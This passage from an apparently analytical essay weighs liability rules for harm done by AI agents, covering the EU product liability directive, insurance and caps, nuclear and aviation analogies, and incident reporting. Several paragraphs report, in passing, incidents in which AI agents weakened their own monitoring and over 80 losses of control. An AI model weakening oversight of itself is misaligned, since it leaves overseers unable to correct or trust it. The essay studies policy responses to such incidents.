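The family has the better claim. The developer would argue that the service it sold in Canada was never on the EU market, and the family would answer that French customers use the same model. This question appears unsettled. The dealer could more easily show that its agent was never on the EU market, because it built it for its own use in Canada. French law also imposes strict liability for damage done by things in a person's keeping, but lawyers disagree about whether this covers software.

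The hospital group can't use the product liability rules, because it isn't a natural person and its records are professional data. It would have to prove that two overseas companies were at fault, and those companies hold most of the evidence. If it won, it would still have to enforce the judgment abroad. Courts in California and Ontario generally recognise foreign judgments for compensation, but the defendants could contest recognition and add years to the case.

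The claimants in this example have a court to sue in and a law to sue under, but they lack evidence and perhaps a defendant who can pay. The Paris signatories could help with the evidence by agreeing to let courts in one country quickly obtain an agent's transcripts from a company in another.

### Insurance, caps and a single liable operator

Compulsory insurance would help victims get paid even if whoever is liable lacks the money, which is why most countries require it for cars. An insurer might also inspect a developer's test environment before agreeing to cover the developer. But insurers have few past losses on which to base a price, and one flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. A government that made insurance compulsory before anyone was willing to sell it would effectively ban the activity. The EU's directive does not require insurance, but the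 Commission has to report on its availability by December 2030.

A cap on liability would make insurance easier to sell but weaken the incentive to be careful. Suppose a safety measure costs €50 million and cuts the chance of a €20 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents expected damage of €100 million (0.5% of €20 billion), so it is worth buying. With a cap of €1 billion, the measure reduces the developer's expected liability by only €5 million, so a developer that looked only at its own costs would not buy it. Bankruptcy has the same effect as a cap, since a company worth €1 billion can't lose more than that.

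European governments cannot add a cap to the new product rules, because Article 15 of the directive forbids national laws and contracts from limiting a company's liability to an injured person. The 1985 directive had let countries set a ceiling of no less than €70 million for deaths and injuries from identical products with the same defect. The EU removed that option, choosing to protect victims over giving companies certainty.

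Nuclear law combines insurance with concentrated liability. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator of a nuclear plant is strictly liable for an accident. Victims can't sue the plant's suppliers, so they know to bring their claims against the operator. The operator must hold insurance or another financial guarantee, its country can limit the amount it owes, and the courts of one country generally hear all the claims.

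The Fukushima accident showed that the required insurance can cover only a small part of the damage. Japan, which then belonged to neither convention, had a similar law but did not cap the operator's liability. The law required the operator, TEPCO, to have financial cover of 120 billion yen for the site. Compensation has since passed 10 trillion yen, more than 80 times as much, and TEPCO could pay it only with large support from the state. Japanese courts also rejected claims against the companies that made the reactors. A government that adopted this model for AI should therefore expect to pay for the worst accidents itself.

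Such a law would also have to define who the operator is. A nuclear plant has one licensed operator, while the Lille case involves a developer and a dealer, and other cases might also involve a cloud company or someone who had modified the model. Making only the developer liable would give victims a rich defendant, but the dealer would have less reason to limit what its agent could do. If only the dealer were liable, it might be unable to compensate the victims. Developers of open-weight models also have reason to object to being held liable, because they can't switch off copies on other people's computers.

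A narrower scheme could avoid some of this. According to Stanciuc, Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. It would cover a handful of rich developers and leave ordinary business customers under the existing law. It would be poorly suited to other large-scale harm, such as help with a biological weapon.

Air travel has a compromise in which the liability rule depends on the amount of damages. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, an airline must pay for a passenger's death or injury in an accident without proof of fault, up to roughly $200,000. Above that, it must still pay unless it proves that it wasn't negligent or that only someone else was to blame. A similar rule for AI would guarantee victims a minimum, and a developer that wanted to avoid paying the rest would have to produce its own transcripts. But unlike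 an airline passenger, someone harmed by an AI agent may not know which company to sue, because they may not know whose model it was.

### Whether liability discourages reporting

An incident report often identifies a victim, a cause and a mistake, which is much of what a claimant needs. California's complaint shows how a company's disclosures can be used against it. Boone notes that the complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure about the weakened monitoring, and a research report in which the company found more capable models harder to supervise. The figure of more than 80 losses of control also came from OpenAI. A company lawyer who read the complaint might well advise against publishing similar findings.

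The Attorney General of California alleges that OpenAI was already withholding information, answering subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Even by the state's account, though, legal pressure produced a figure that had not been disclosed voluntarily.

Liability can also make hiding an incident more expensive. Under the EU's directive, a victim has three years to sue from the day they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. A developer that conceals its role can delay the start of that period, so it may face a claim for much longer, generally up to ten years after the product went on sale. If it refuses to disclose evidence in court, the judge presumes a defect.

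One detail of the directive may discourage developers from being candid about open-weight models. Someone who substantially modifies a product and puts it on the market takes on a manufacturer's liability. Where no product-safety rule sets the threshold, a modification is substantial only if the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee it. Under a literal reading, if a developer's risk assessment predicted that people would remove the model's safeguards, removing them would not be a substantial modification, and the developer could be the only manufacturer left to sue. The developer could still argue that the defect arose after release, but it would have been better protected if it had left the prediction out.

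Aviation rules protect people who report safety problems, but airlines remain liable for damage. In the United States, pilots and others can report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names. If a pilot broke a rule unintentionally and reported it within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A 2014 EU regulation stops employers from punishing staff for honest mistakes they report, though not for wilful misconduct or gross disregard of an obvious risk. American law also bars the use of official accident investigators' reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, but injured passengers can still sue the airline.

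A similar rule for AI would suit near misses, such as the incident in which agents weakened their own monitoring. OpenAI could report the event promptly, and neither a regulator nor a claimant could use the report against the company. The rule would not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, because that incident had a victim.

The comparison is weaker on independence, because NASA and the accident investigators don't work for the airlines, while AI developers mostly investigate themselves. A developer could put its most damaging facts into a protected report to keep them out of court. The law should therefore protect the report but not the underlying records. Under this rule, California could not have quoted a protected report on the weakened monitoring, but it could still have demanded the agents' transcripts.
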